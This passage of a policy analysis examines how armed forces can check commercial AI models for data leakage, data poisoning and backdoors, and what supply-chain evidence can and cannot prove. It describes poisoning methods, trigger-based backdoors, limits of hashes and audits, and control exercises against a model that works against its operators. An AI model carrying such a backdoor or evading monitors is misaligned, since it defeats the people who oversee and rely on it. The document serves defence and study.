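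Other governments have used commercial models in the same way. In Mali, a consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system that drew on data from mobile phone operators, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic also says that a group it links to Russian espionage used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In both cases the government or its spies supplied the sensitive information, and the model made it easier to handle.

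All of this evidence is limited to what companies notice on their own services. Fortune (2026) quotes Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind, who argues that a sanctioned state is less likely to be detected if it downloads an open model and runs it locally. Anthropic found a user in China who was already partly doing this, running a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to choose which air defences to suppress. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. Cutting such users off from American chatbots may slow them down, but they would still have their self-hosted models.

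### Leaks of data that a military adds

The military's own reports are a more promising target, because most of them aren't on the web or for sale. If a model memorised a secret report, extracting it could give an adversary new information.

The risk of a model revealing personal data depends heavily on how the military adds the data. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so traces of the reports can stay in every copy of the model. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that both pretrained and fine-tuned models can leak training data after deployment, and gives the example of medical models fine-tuned on patient records. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a report pasted into a prompt enters them only if someone later trains on that conversation. The report is still exposed to anyone who can read the conversation or the provider's logs. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Craig Martell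 of the Pentagon's AI office, who said that entering something into a public AI tool is "analogous to a public release of that information". That is a sensible rule for a public chatbot, but too strict for a service that the department runs on its own network.

An outsider who wanted to query a fine-tuned model on an isolated classified network would need to recruit a user, break in or steal a copy of the weights. An adversary could still practise attacks on the public version, as Khlaaf and colleagues warn, but that version was not trained on the classified data.

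Isolation has no effect on what the model has memorised. Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tunes one model on reports from two informant networks, and each analyst has clearance for only one of them. The agency's document system would block an analyst from opening the wrong file, but the model has no record of which analyst may see which information. An analyst could accidentally learn the name of an informant in the other network. Isolation also fails if the enemy captures the equipment. A model on a laptop near the front may have no network connection, but whoever picks up the laptop can query it as often as they like.

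An agency can avoid most of this risk by not training on the reports. It can keep them in a database with the usual permissions and have the software add to each prompt only what that user is allowed to read. The remaining memorisation risk comes from data already used to train the model. This approach doesn't protect against a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompts, like the one Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted.

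An agency that does need to fine-tune on secrets has an advantage over anyone who studies web data, because it knows exactly what it put in. It can add invented informants to the training set and have testers try to extract them. If the testers recover even a few, real informants are probably at risk too. Finding none would be weaker evidence of safety, since the enemy may have better methods. The agency should repeat the test after any further training, even on harmless material, given what Zhang and Mireshghallah found. *Retracing the Past* describes a related result, in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed the safety training of production models by fine-tuning them on public data and got them to reproduce training text. Safety training against repeating memorised text is therefore not dependable once a customer starts to fine-tune.

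### Whether any defence prevents exposure

Khlaaf and colleagues claim that "no effective approaches exist" that reliably prevent the exposure of personal data in current foundation models, fine-tuned or not. In support, they cite one study of machine unlearning, the practice of altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "Simple Models are Vulnerable".

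Bertran and colleagues studied an attacker who sees a model before and after its owner deletes one person's record. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the change in the model's few weights reveals the deleted record almost exactly. The researchers extended the attack to some other models, but language models are very different because they have billions of weights and developers usually change many things between releases. The paper gives good reason to be careful about deleting records from small models, but it can't support a claim about every defence for foundation models.

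Developers already remove duplicates from training data, which is the easiest defence. This should help a great deal, because repetition strongly increases memorisation. But the software compares documents or long passages, so it will keep two different articles that contain the same phone number.

Filtering removes the personal details themselves. Software is good at spotting an email address, which has a fixed format, but much worse at recognising that "the tall sergeant who runs the bakery on Mill Street" identifies somebody. Even with a target as obvious as a face, filtering missed 102 million in CommonPool. A perfect filter would also remove information that intelligence users want a model to have, such as who the enemy's defence minister is.

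Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. Let *A* be the training method, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one example. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible resulting models *S*,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

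If ε is small, an attacker who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether the example was in the training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including any one example could make a given outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. Google tested whether the model would continue passages from its training data and found no detectable memorisation.

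The guarantee applies to single examples, each a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so it weakens when one person's data appears in several. If somebody's address appears in ten examples, the factor becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the guarantee no longer offers any practical protection. Google says the model was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few armed forces would accept that for a general assistant. They might more readily accept some loss of usefulness in a small round of fine-tuning on secret reports, where the developer could start from a capable model and count everything about one informant as a single example.

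Unlearning has a poor record on larger models too, so Khlaaf and colleagues may have been right for reasons they didn't give. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested language models after unlearning was used to remove their knowledge of certain texts. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. This rose to 83% after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that a model can run on smaller machines. A military that compresses a model for use on a vehicle might therefore restore data that its supplier had removed. *Private Memorization Editing* describes a more targeted approach, which edits a model to suppress personal details it is known to have memorised. This could help with details the developer has found, but probably not with those it has missed.

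The claim is too strong if taken literally, because differential privacy does prevent a defined kind of exposure in a small language model. It is much closer to true of the large commercial models that armed forces want to use. A buyer should assume that those models have memorised some personal data and that no supplier can remove all of it. Whether this is a reason to refuse a model depends on how much an adversary gains from the data.

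### What a model adds to data already on sale

Data brokers sell personal data on American soldiers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University approached brokers as ordinary customers and bought records on active-duty personnel for as little as 12 cents each. The records included names, health conditions, finances and religion. The researchers made some of the purchases through a website with an Asian domain name. Brokers also offered location data, which the researchers chose not to buy.

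An intelligence service that could choose between a data broker and a model would surely go to the broker, even if the model looked cheaper. A broker's customer can ask for soldiers and gets a table with labelled columns. Nasr and colleagues paid only about two cents for each passage they extracted from ChatGPT, but those passages were about random people, and many weren't about people at all.

US Central Command said it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries exploiting commercial location data, according to Lawfare. A 2024 executive order restricts bulk sales of sensitive data to countries of concern, but Khlaaf and colleagues object that the restrictions don't cover models trained on such data. This is a gap in the order, but it matters much less than the direct trade in data, because a phone's location from last Tuesday is far more useful for targeting than anything a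 model memorised from a web page two years ago.

Critics of military AI reasonably reply that combining personal data and making it easy to query is itself the harm. A person's gym visits, purchases and social media posts may each reveal little, but together they can show where that person sleeps, worships and works. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in Just Security, warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". On this view, it doesn't matter much that a broker sells the same records, because until recently nobody had enough analysts to read them all.

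Just Security concedes that agencies combined such data long before language models, with tools like Palantir's Gotham. Those tools mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts. An analyst can also ask it for everyone with a given characteristic, such as people who might attend a certain protest.

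The reply works as an argument about how people use models, but it does little to support removing personal data from training, because the files being combined come from brokers, phone companies and thieves. Limits on data sales, on what data an agency may give a model and on what its staff may ask it would all address the harm more directly.

These limits matter for the Pentagon as much as for its enemies. According to Just Security, the US military has reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and access to a database that gains over 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. A commercial model on a classified network could let users search such data in plain language. An adversary who broke into the network would then have a much better source of information about people than the model's training data. The group that Anthropic links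 to Russian espionage has already shown an interest in this kind of target by taking more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

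## What to ask of suppliers, and what their evidence can prove

Testing can make a backdoor less likely without ruling it out, so a buyer also has reason to ask how the supplier made the model. Supply-chain assurance is evidence from suppliers and auditors that a product's components are what the supplier says they are and that nobody has tampered with them. AI developers can provide some of this evidence today. But most available techniques check whether a file has changed, and an adversary can poison training data by publishing web pages, without changing anyone's files.

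### Signed model weights

A model reaches its customer as a set of large files. To sign them, the developer computes a hash, a short number that a standard formula derives from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key. The buyer can use the matching public key to confirm that the files are exactly those the developer signed.

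Software companies have used signatures for decades, and they work against a real danger, that somebody will swap a file between the developer and the customer. In RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, Melina Beykou describes a 2025 attack in which intruders compromised a few popular software packages in a public registry and reached as many as 25,000 projects that relied on them. AI models circulate in a similar way. The public platform Hugging Face hosted over 2.5 million models in February 2026, and a defence contractor might start from any of them.

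Signatures suit military networks particularly well because the models on them change rarely and all at once. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on a Pentagon system. A newer version has to replace the old one completely. The buyer can check the signature and repeat its tests at each replacement.

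A developer's signature shows that a model's weights haven't changed since they were signed, but they may already have contained a backdoor. The signature proves nothing if an intruder has stolen the signing key. A buyer should also want a signature on the system prompt, since it affects the model's answers too. AI Now's Heidy Khlaaf blamed a change to Grok's system prompt for its praise of Hitler.

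### A bill of materials

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. The US government recognised the importance of such lists for software in 2021. Beykou explains that they let a buyer find out sooner whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product. A list for an AI model can also include its training datasets and its parent models, which are the models the developer started from or used to generate synthetic examples. The two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for models and datasets, so a supplier doesn't have to invent a format.

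Suppose researchers discover in 2027 that a public dataset contains several hundred documents with a trigger. An armed force with a bill of materials for each of its 30 models could find out the same afternoon which of them were trained on that dataset. Without these lists, it would have to write to every supplier and rely on them to reply promptly and honestly.

The list is much less useful before anyone has discovered a problem. An entry that reads "Common Crawl, 2019 to 2026" is accurate but covers billions of pages by unknown people. The supplier also writes the list, and a buyer can't confirm it by inspecting the model's weights. A supplier that built on an open model can name that model, but can't list its training data if its makers never published it. RUSI's commentary describes the resulting stalemate, in which customers lack the access to check and each supplier can reasonably reply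 that it is only one part of a longer supply chain.

### Hashes that fix a dataset

A developer can hash a dataset as well as a model. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) recommends using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every item, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing one word in one document changes the root. The developer can prove that a document belongs to a dataset of a billion documents by showing about 30 hashes, without revealing any other document.

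This should appeal to a supplier that fears copyright lawsuits, because it can hand over the root with the model and keep the data private. If an investigator asks for the data two years later, the supplier can't substitute a cleaner version, because it wouldn't match the root.

Hashing is a mature technique, but public datasets have used it inconsistently. When Carlini and colleagues studied the risk from lapsed web domains, two old collections of face pictures had suitable hashes, but almost every independent download tool ignored them. LAION had published hashes of its web addresses and captions, which don't protect the pictures. COYO-700M used a looser kind of hash that tolerates harmless changes but that a skilled attacker can fool. Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of all ten datasets in their study, and six adopted the recommended check. The researchers also added support for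 it to the most popular download tool. Even so, three datasets released after their paper first appeared had no hashes.

One reason for the reluctance is that websites constantly change their pictures innocently, for example by resizing or compressing them. By August 2022, nine months after LAION-400M came out, 183 million of its roughly 408 million pictures no longer closely matched the originals. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of the affected websites and found nothing malicious. A strict hash check would still have discarded about 45% of the dataset. A developer that stores its own copy of the data, as Common Crawl does with web pages, avoids this problem.

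Hashes don't help against edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, because the false text is in the official copy from the start. Carlini and colleagues propose two other defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to make an edit, or it could keep recent edits out of the snapshot until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. The delay looks stronger, since an attacker could respond to a random order by vandalising more articles in the hope that some are copied before the edits are reversed. Neither defence would stop a false edit that moderators find plausible and leave in place.

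### A poisoned page with a perfect hash

Suppose a hostile government secretly runs a website with a page about one of its missile launchers. On 1 March, when the page is accurate, a dataset maker records its hash and publishes it in a list. In May, the government rewrites the page to describe the launcher as a farm vehicle. An AI developer who downloads the page in July computes its hash, sees that it differs from the one on the list and discards the page, which keeps the false description out of the training data.

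The second page called the launcher a farm vehicle from the day it went online, so the dataset maker recorded the hash of a false page in March. The developer's hash in July matches it, and so will the hash in every later audit, because the text has not changed. The developer could also sign the dataset, list it in a bill of materials and give the buyer the root. All of this evidence would be accurate, but the model would still learn that the launcher is a farm vehicle.

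In the Wikipedia attack, the hash matches only the poisoned text, even if editors correct the article an hour after the snapshot. A developer who swapped in the corrected article would therefore fail the check.

A hash shows that a document is the same one somebody collected earlier, but not whether it was honest at the time. Knowing the source doesn't settle that either. Investigators know exactly which websites make up Russia's Pravda network, but the articles are still propaganda. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in saved copies of web pages would have passed a check of their sources, because the pages around them belonged to people who had no part in the attack.

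This limits what the traceability Khlaaf and colleagues want could achieve, even if a developer somehow provided it for every page. Traceability would let a buyer exclude sources it distrusts and help investigators find the origin of a bad document after an incident. Both uses are valuable, and the second is close to how an aircraft manufacturer uses its steel records. But web pages differ from steel because their authors can write them to deceive an inspector.

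### Records of filtering and annotation

A supplier can log every rule its filters applied, how much text each rule removed and which sources that text came from. Developers probably have much of this information already, because they need it for their own engineering. The log shows that the filters ran, but it is weak evidence that they caught poisoned documents, because poisoned documents from published attacks passed public filters almost as often as clean ones did.

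Records of annotation are more useful because there are few enough annotators and examples to check. Suppose 200 contractors each write 500 post-training examples, 100,000 in all, and one of them is a saboteur who poisons 100. In one published experiment, that many poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. If a second person reviews a random 10% of all the examples, the chance that none of the poisoned ones is reviewed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if reviewers recognise only one in five of the poisoned examples they see, the chance that they catch none rises to about 13%.

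A buyer can do this kind of calculation for a real supplier if it knows how many examples each worker contributed, how many a second person checked and how often the two disagreed. A log that links each example to a worker also lets the developer remove all of a suspect worker's examples and retrain. Neither the calculation nor the removal is possible for anonymous web text.

Dahme's experiment shows how few labels an attacker may need to change, at least for a small model. He trained a classifier to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars made it misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Those 48 were about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training, so the headline figure of 0.5% of the data understates the attack.

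The overall score barely moved because trucks were so rare. Missing every item in a category lowers overall accuracy by at most that category's share of the test data. If enemy launchers make up 0.5% of a test set, a model could miss every one of them and its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. A buyer should ask for results on each category that matters to the mission. Those results would reveal a crude attack like this one, but not a backdoor that activates only when a trigger is present.

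Dahme concludes that signed and hashed records are the only reliable defence against such attacks. These records would reveal whether someone had altered a label after the developer recorded it. But if an annotator entered "car" for a truck, the developer would sign the wrong label, and the records would not reveal it.

### Audit by cleared outsiders

An auditor with a security clearance can examine training data that a company won't publish and search it for terms that a government won't disclose. Suppose an armed force worries that an enemy has learned the code name of a secret operation and planted it in the data as a trigger. The force can't send the code name to a commercial supplier, but a cleared auditor could search the supplier's data for it. Any page with the code name on it would be alarming, whatever else the page contained.

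The Pentagon already examines its AI suppliers in several ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the checks on Anthropic. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the government separately approved Claude for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified work. Before each new Claude model is deployed, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

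This is more scrutiny than most commercial software gets, but it covers premises, staff, cloud security and the behaviour of the finished model, not the training data. Newer proposals also mostly concern finished models. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing by the National Security Agency under an executive order of June 2026, and reports that OpenAI wrote to California's governor in October in support of annual independent audits. An audit that a supplier has agreed to in principle may not give the auditor access to the training data, so a contract should specify that access.

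Even with full access to the training data, auditors can't read enough of it to tell whether it has been poisoned. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, divided into documents as long as those in the gibberish experiments, contains about 9 billion documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, auditors would have to draw about 107 million at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute per document, that is nearly 900 years of full-time work for one person. Software can search the whole corpus for a known phrase or for suspiciously repeated strings, but it will miss poisoned documents that don't contain the trigger.

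### Proof that a model was trained on the declared data

A supplier could show an auditor a clean dataset and deliver a model trained on something else. Ruling this out requires evidence that training on the declared data produces the delivered model's weights.

The obvious check is for an auditor to repeat the training, which would cost about as much as the original run. The new model would also differ slightly from the original, because chips that work in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors build up. The auditor would have to judge whether the two models were close enough.

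In a method that needs less computation, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used between copies. The auditor repeats a random sample of these stretches of training and checks that each ends near the next saved copy. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 50. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 of them, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one. If the developer used it in only one, the chance falls to 5%. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch a supplier that lies about a large part of its data, but likely to miss an insider who adds a few hundred documents.

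The developer and the auditor can also agree on the source of random numbers before training starts. This would block the method that Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide a backdoor in the randomness. It is the only measure here aimed at that attack.

A stronger version uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. The developer publishes the root of its dataset, then proves mathematically that running a given training program on that dataset produces the delivered weights, without revealing the data. Such proofs take far more computing than the training. Researchers have produced them for small models, but no supplier is known to have produced one for a model as large as those on the Pentagon's networks, and one is unlikely soon.

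Statistical tests need only the finished model, but they prove less. Tests for whether a particular text was in the training data barely beat guessing on large pretrained models. A dataset owner can plant hidden marks, as Bouaziz and colleagues did, and later show that a model learned from that dataset. A buyer worried about sabotage would want to know that the model learned from nothing else, which is much harder to show.

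Even perfect proof would pass the second launcher page, since the supplier declared it and trained on it.

| Evidence | Maturity in 2026 | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model weights | Mature and cheap | The buyer has the files that the developer signed | Anything wrong with the weights before signing; a stolen key |
| Bill of materials | Formats exist; the contents depend on the supplier | Which datasets and parent models the supplier declares | Omissions; who wrote the web text; parents with no list of their own |
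| Hashes of a dataset | Mature technique, patchy use | Nobody has changed the data since the developer fixed it | Documents poisoned before that; whether the model used this data |
| Filtering and annotation records | Feasible now; developers rarely disclose them | Which checks the supplier says it ran and who contributed each example | Poison that passed the checks; false entries |
| Audit by cleared outsiders | Routine for facilities and finished models, not for training data | What the auditors searched for and found | Triggers nobody thought to search for; poison without a visible trigger |
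| Proof of training on declared data | Experimental for large models | The declared data produced these weights, with varying confidence | Poison in the declared data; small additions that spot checks miss |

### Which rules bind a military supplier

No law or guidance described here yet routinely gives a US military buyer all of this evidence. The closest official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2025. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and provenance records, and they discuss both of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. They also advise customers to consider requiring model suppliers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known material,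 a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully sign it. The guidance has no legal force unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It gives engineers a common vocabulary for poisoning, backdoors and other attacks, and reviews the defences and their limits. A contract can use its terms to specify what a supplier must test for, but the report contains no requirements that a company could be certified as meeting.

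Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 goes further. It requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks that include data poisoning, and then to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such AI. This is the most promising of the rules for a military buyer because Congress wrote it for defence procurement. However, it immediately binds only the Pentagon, and a supplier has to comply once the requirements are in its contract. Their value will depend on whether they make suppliers provide evidence about pretraining data or mainly about the security of servers and staff.

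The two disclosure laws apply mostly to civilian products. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells its model to European civilians must still publish a training-data summary, which armed forces can also read. California's AB 2013 likewise exempts versions made for defence that a company offers only to federal bodies.

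Britain relies more on guidance. According to RUSI's commentary, British defence procurement imposes basic cybersecurity requirements, but these only partly cover third-party models and a developer's choice of data. In the United States, *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group ARI, likewise argues that existing federal frameworks were not designed for threats such as data poisoning. ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure and Congress to authorise security baselines.

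US law gives the Pentagon strong powers to exclude suppliers. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert its design or integrity. A backdoor that a foreign government planted through web text would fit this definition well. But the power to exclude suppliers doesn't oblige them to show where their data came from, and the Pentagon's best-known use of it against an AI developer concerned a different issue.

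### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

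Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum, parts of which resemble AI Now's argument. He described Claude as a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and warned that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But he worried that Anthropic itself would disable or alter Claude during a military operation, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues worry about an outsider whom neither the supplier nor the customer has noticed.

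Michael also wrote that the risk rose to an unacceptable level as Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, then supposedly asked for a say in operational decisions, and later took the dispute to the press and questioned how the military had used its technology. None of these events changed Claude's training data or who had written it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026 and had cleared the company for classified work while the usage restrictions were in force.

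The court case weakened the fears about backdoors and new data. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed Claude model can't change on its own and that the company has no access to it. The government dropped its claim about post-deployment access and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

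Lin also noted that the Pentagon's record doesn't explain why its own tests of each model would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. The Pentagon could reasonably have argued that tests on realistic prompts would probably miss a backdoor. But that argument may not have helped its case, since it applies equally to the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that the Pentagon wanted to use instead.

The second designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has survived so far. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that this law also covers the risk that somebody may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read the law as requiring no malice, so it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates.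 Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because contract negotiations failed, while Lin thought it had acted to punish criticism. Neither court thought the Pentagon acted because it couldn't trace Claude's training data. Its choice of OpenAI and xAI as replacements also suggests that this wasn't the reason. Anthropic disclosed more about how it acquires data than either company did in the 2025 transparency index, so a buyer mainly concerned with provenance would have had little reason to prefer them.

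For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the August ruling left the department free to change suppliers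 by lawful means.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that, under the surviving designation, contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. To do that, a contractor needs to know which model is inside each tool it sells. A dispute over terms of use may therefore lead companies to compile a partial bill of materials, which would list the models but not their training data.

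### How hard a buyer can push

Unlike most customers of a large AI company, the Pentagon doesn't have to accept standard terms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. A month later, he told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and then gave it up over two exceptions to the clause. A customer willing to give up a model over contract terms could probably also get a list of datasets and parent models, particularly with several suppliers competing for the same networks. A smaller ally that buys the same model has much less bargaining power and might do better to negotiate jointly with others.

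The Pentagon has shown less interest in using its leverage this way. The same January memorandum, as quoted by ARI, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agrees will resist anything that delays a contract by a year.

Several of the measures would cause almost no delay. A supplier can sign its weights and system prompt in an afternoon. If it has kept its training data in order, computing a root is routine and reveals nothing about the data's contents. It should already know its parent models. Access for cleared auditors takes longer to arrange and involves trade secrets, so a buyer might require it only for uses in which a planted error could kill people. Beykou also recommends, in general terms, that the requirements match the stakes.

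Two further clauses would place little burden on a supplier and help a lot after an incident. One would require the supplier to tell the buyer promptly if anyone finds poisoned data in a dataset it used. The other would require it to keep the exact training data for as long as the model is in service, so that investigators who discover a trigger in 2028, for example, could search that data.

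## Choosing between a commercial model, a restricted use and a military-exclusive model

Even with good evidence from suppliers, a military buyer has to decide which kind of model to use and what to let it do. It could use a commercial model as supplied, or run the same model on an isolated network and limit its tasks. It could choose a model whose developer has published the training data. Or it could pay for a military-exclusive model built without any commercial model or data.

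### The case for commercial models

The Pentagon's main argument is speed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael says of the department's January 2026 AI strategy, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," and Hegseth says the department is "tapping into America's commercial genius". In the strategy memo, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the department promises to put the country's leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel".

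Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants to concentrate investment on American "asymmetric advantages", which include AI computing and model innovation. Private companies hold most of those advantages, so a military that built its own models would compete with its own country's strongest industry. In Congress, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill also included instructions to integrate commercial AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University.

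The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more careful case in *Off Target* (2026). The paper describes frontier models as having "transformative potential for national security", particularly in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning, and notes that China's army is also trying to integrate language models. CNAS calls the urgency of US policy appropriate. It thinks the main obstacle used to be that models weren't clever enough, but will increasingly be whether anyone can trust them.

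There is some evidence that governments are bad at anticipating what commercial laboratories will produce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA have spent billions on AI, but little of this work anticipated the capabilities of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, and its rivals. A military-exclusive programme that started three years ago might well have delivered an obsolete model.

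Khlaaf and colleagues argue that general capability is the wrong thing to buy, because models built narrowly for one military purpose do that task better and the added risks of commercial models may be out of proportion to any benefit. Their claim about narrow models is convincing for a job like spotting missile launchers in drone pictures, but much less so for translating intercepted messages, where a model needs to know slang, place names and a good deal about the world. One of the two works they cite for this claim is a magazine article about small language models from Apple and Microsoft, which is weak evidence about military tasks.

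Whether the risks are disproportionate depends on the size of the benefits, which neither Khlaaf and colleagues nor the Pentagon's slogans measure. Defense officials also disagree about what the benefit is. In Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026), a Pentagon official wants "functional battlefield tools" that help troops find and strike targets faster, while officials at Special Operations Command describe AI as a way to give troops more time to focus. A buyer could purchase the same model for either purpose but would need very different evidence for each.

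### What each option costs and fixes

The computing for one training run costs less than people often assume. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That run costs about $9 million if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are rough but reasonable assumptions for 2026. On the same assumptions, a run at the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which today's leading models have probably passed, costs about $140 million.

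These figures exclude staff, failed experiments, data licences, post-training and secure buildings, which could easily multiply the total several times. A developer also has to repeat the work when the model becomes outdated. Still, the Pentagon awarded four companies up to $200 million each in 2025, and Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks (2026). For both countries, keeping up with companies that replace their models several times a year is a bigger obstacle than paying for a single training run.

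| Option | Cost to the buyer | Capability | Provenance problem removed | Provenance problem kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model as supplied | Licence and computing; other customers share the cost of training | Highest for general work | None | Unknown web authors and undisclosed annotators |
| Same model, isolated and restricted | Licence, secure hosting and staff to check the output | Same model, fewer uses | None in the data, but a backdoor can do less | A backdoor can still distort what people read |
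| Model with published training data | Often no licence fee; hosting and adaptation; about $9 million in computing to retrain at the size above | Usually lower | Secrecy about the data | Who wrote the web pages, and why |
| Military-exclusive general model | From $9 million to well over $140 million in computing per run, plus staff and data | Uncertain, and probably low without web text | Commercial annotators, and web authors if the developer excludes web text | Web authors if it doesn't; insiders |

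Isolating a model and restricting its use limit the damage it can do, but they give the buyer no new information about its training data. A model that can only translate, on a network with no outside connection, can't run an attacker's program or send secrets abroad, but it could still leave a sentence out of a translation. CNAS recommends testing such limits with exercises in which a red team plays a model that is working against its operators and tries to cause harm without setting off alarms. Such exercises seem particularly useful for a buyer who can't trace the data, because a control that contains a hostile model works whether a foreign government, a careless contractor or the training process made it hostile.

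People call many models "open" because anyone can download their weights, but the developers usually keep the training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, published Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models. An armed force could download such a corpus, search it for secret code names without revealing them to anyone, remove suspicious documents and retrain the model. Outsiders can also find problems in public data. Researchers discovered an activist's trap page in the FineWeb dataset because they could download and inspect it.

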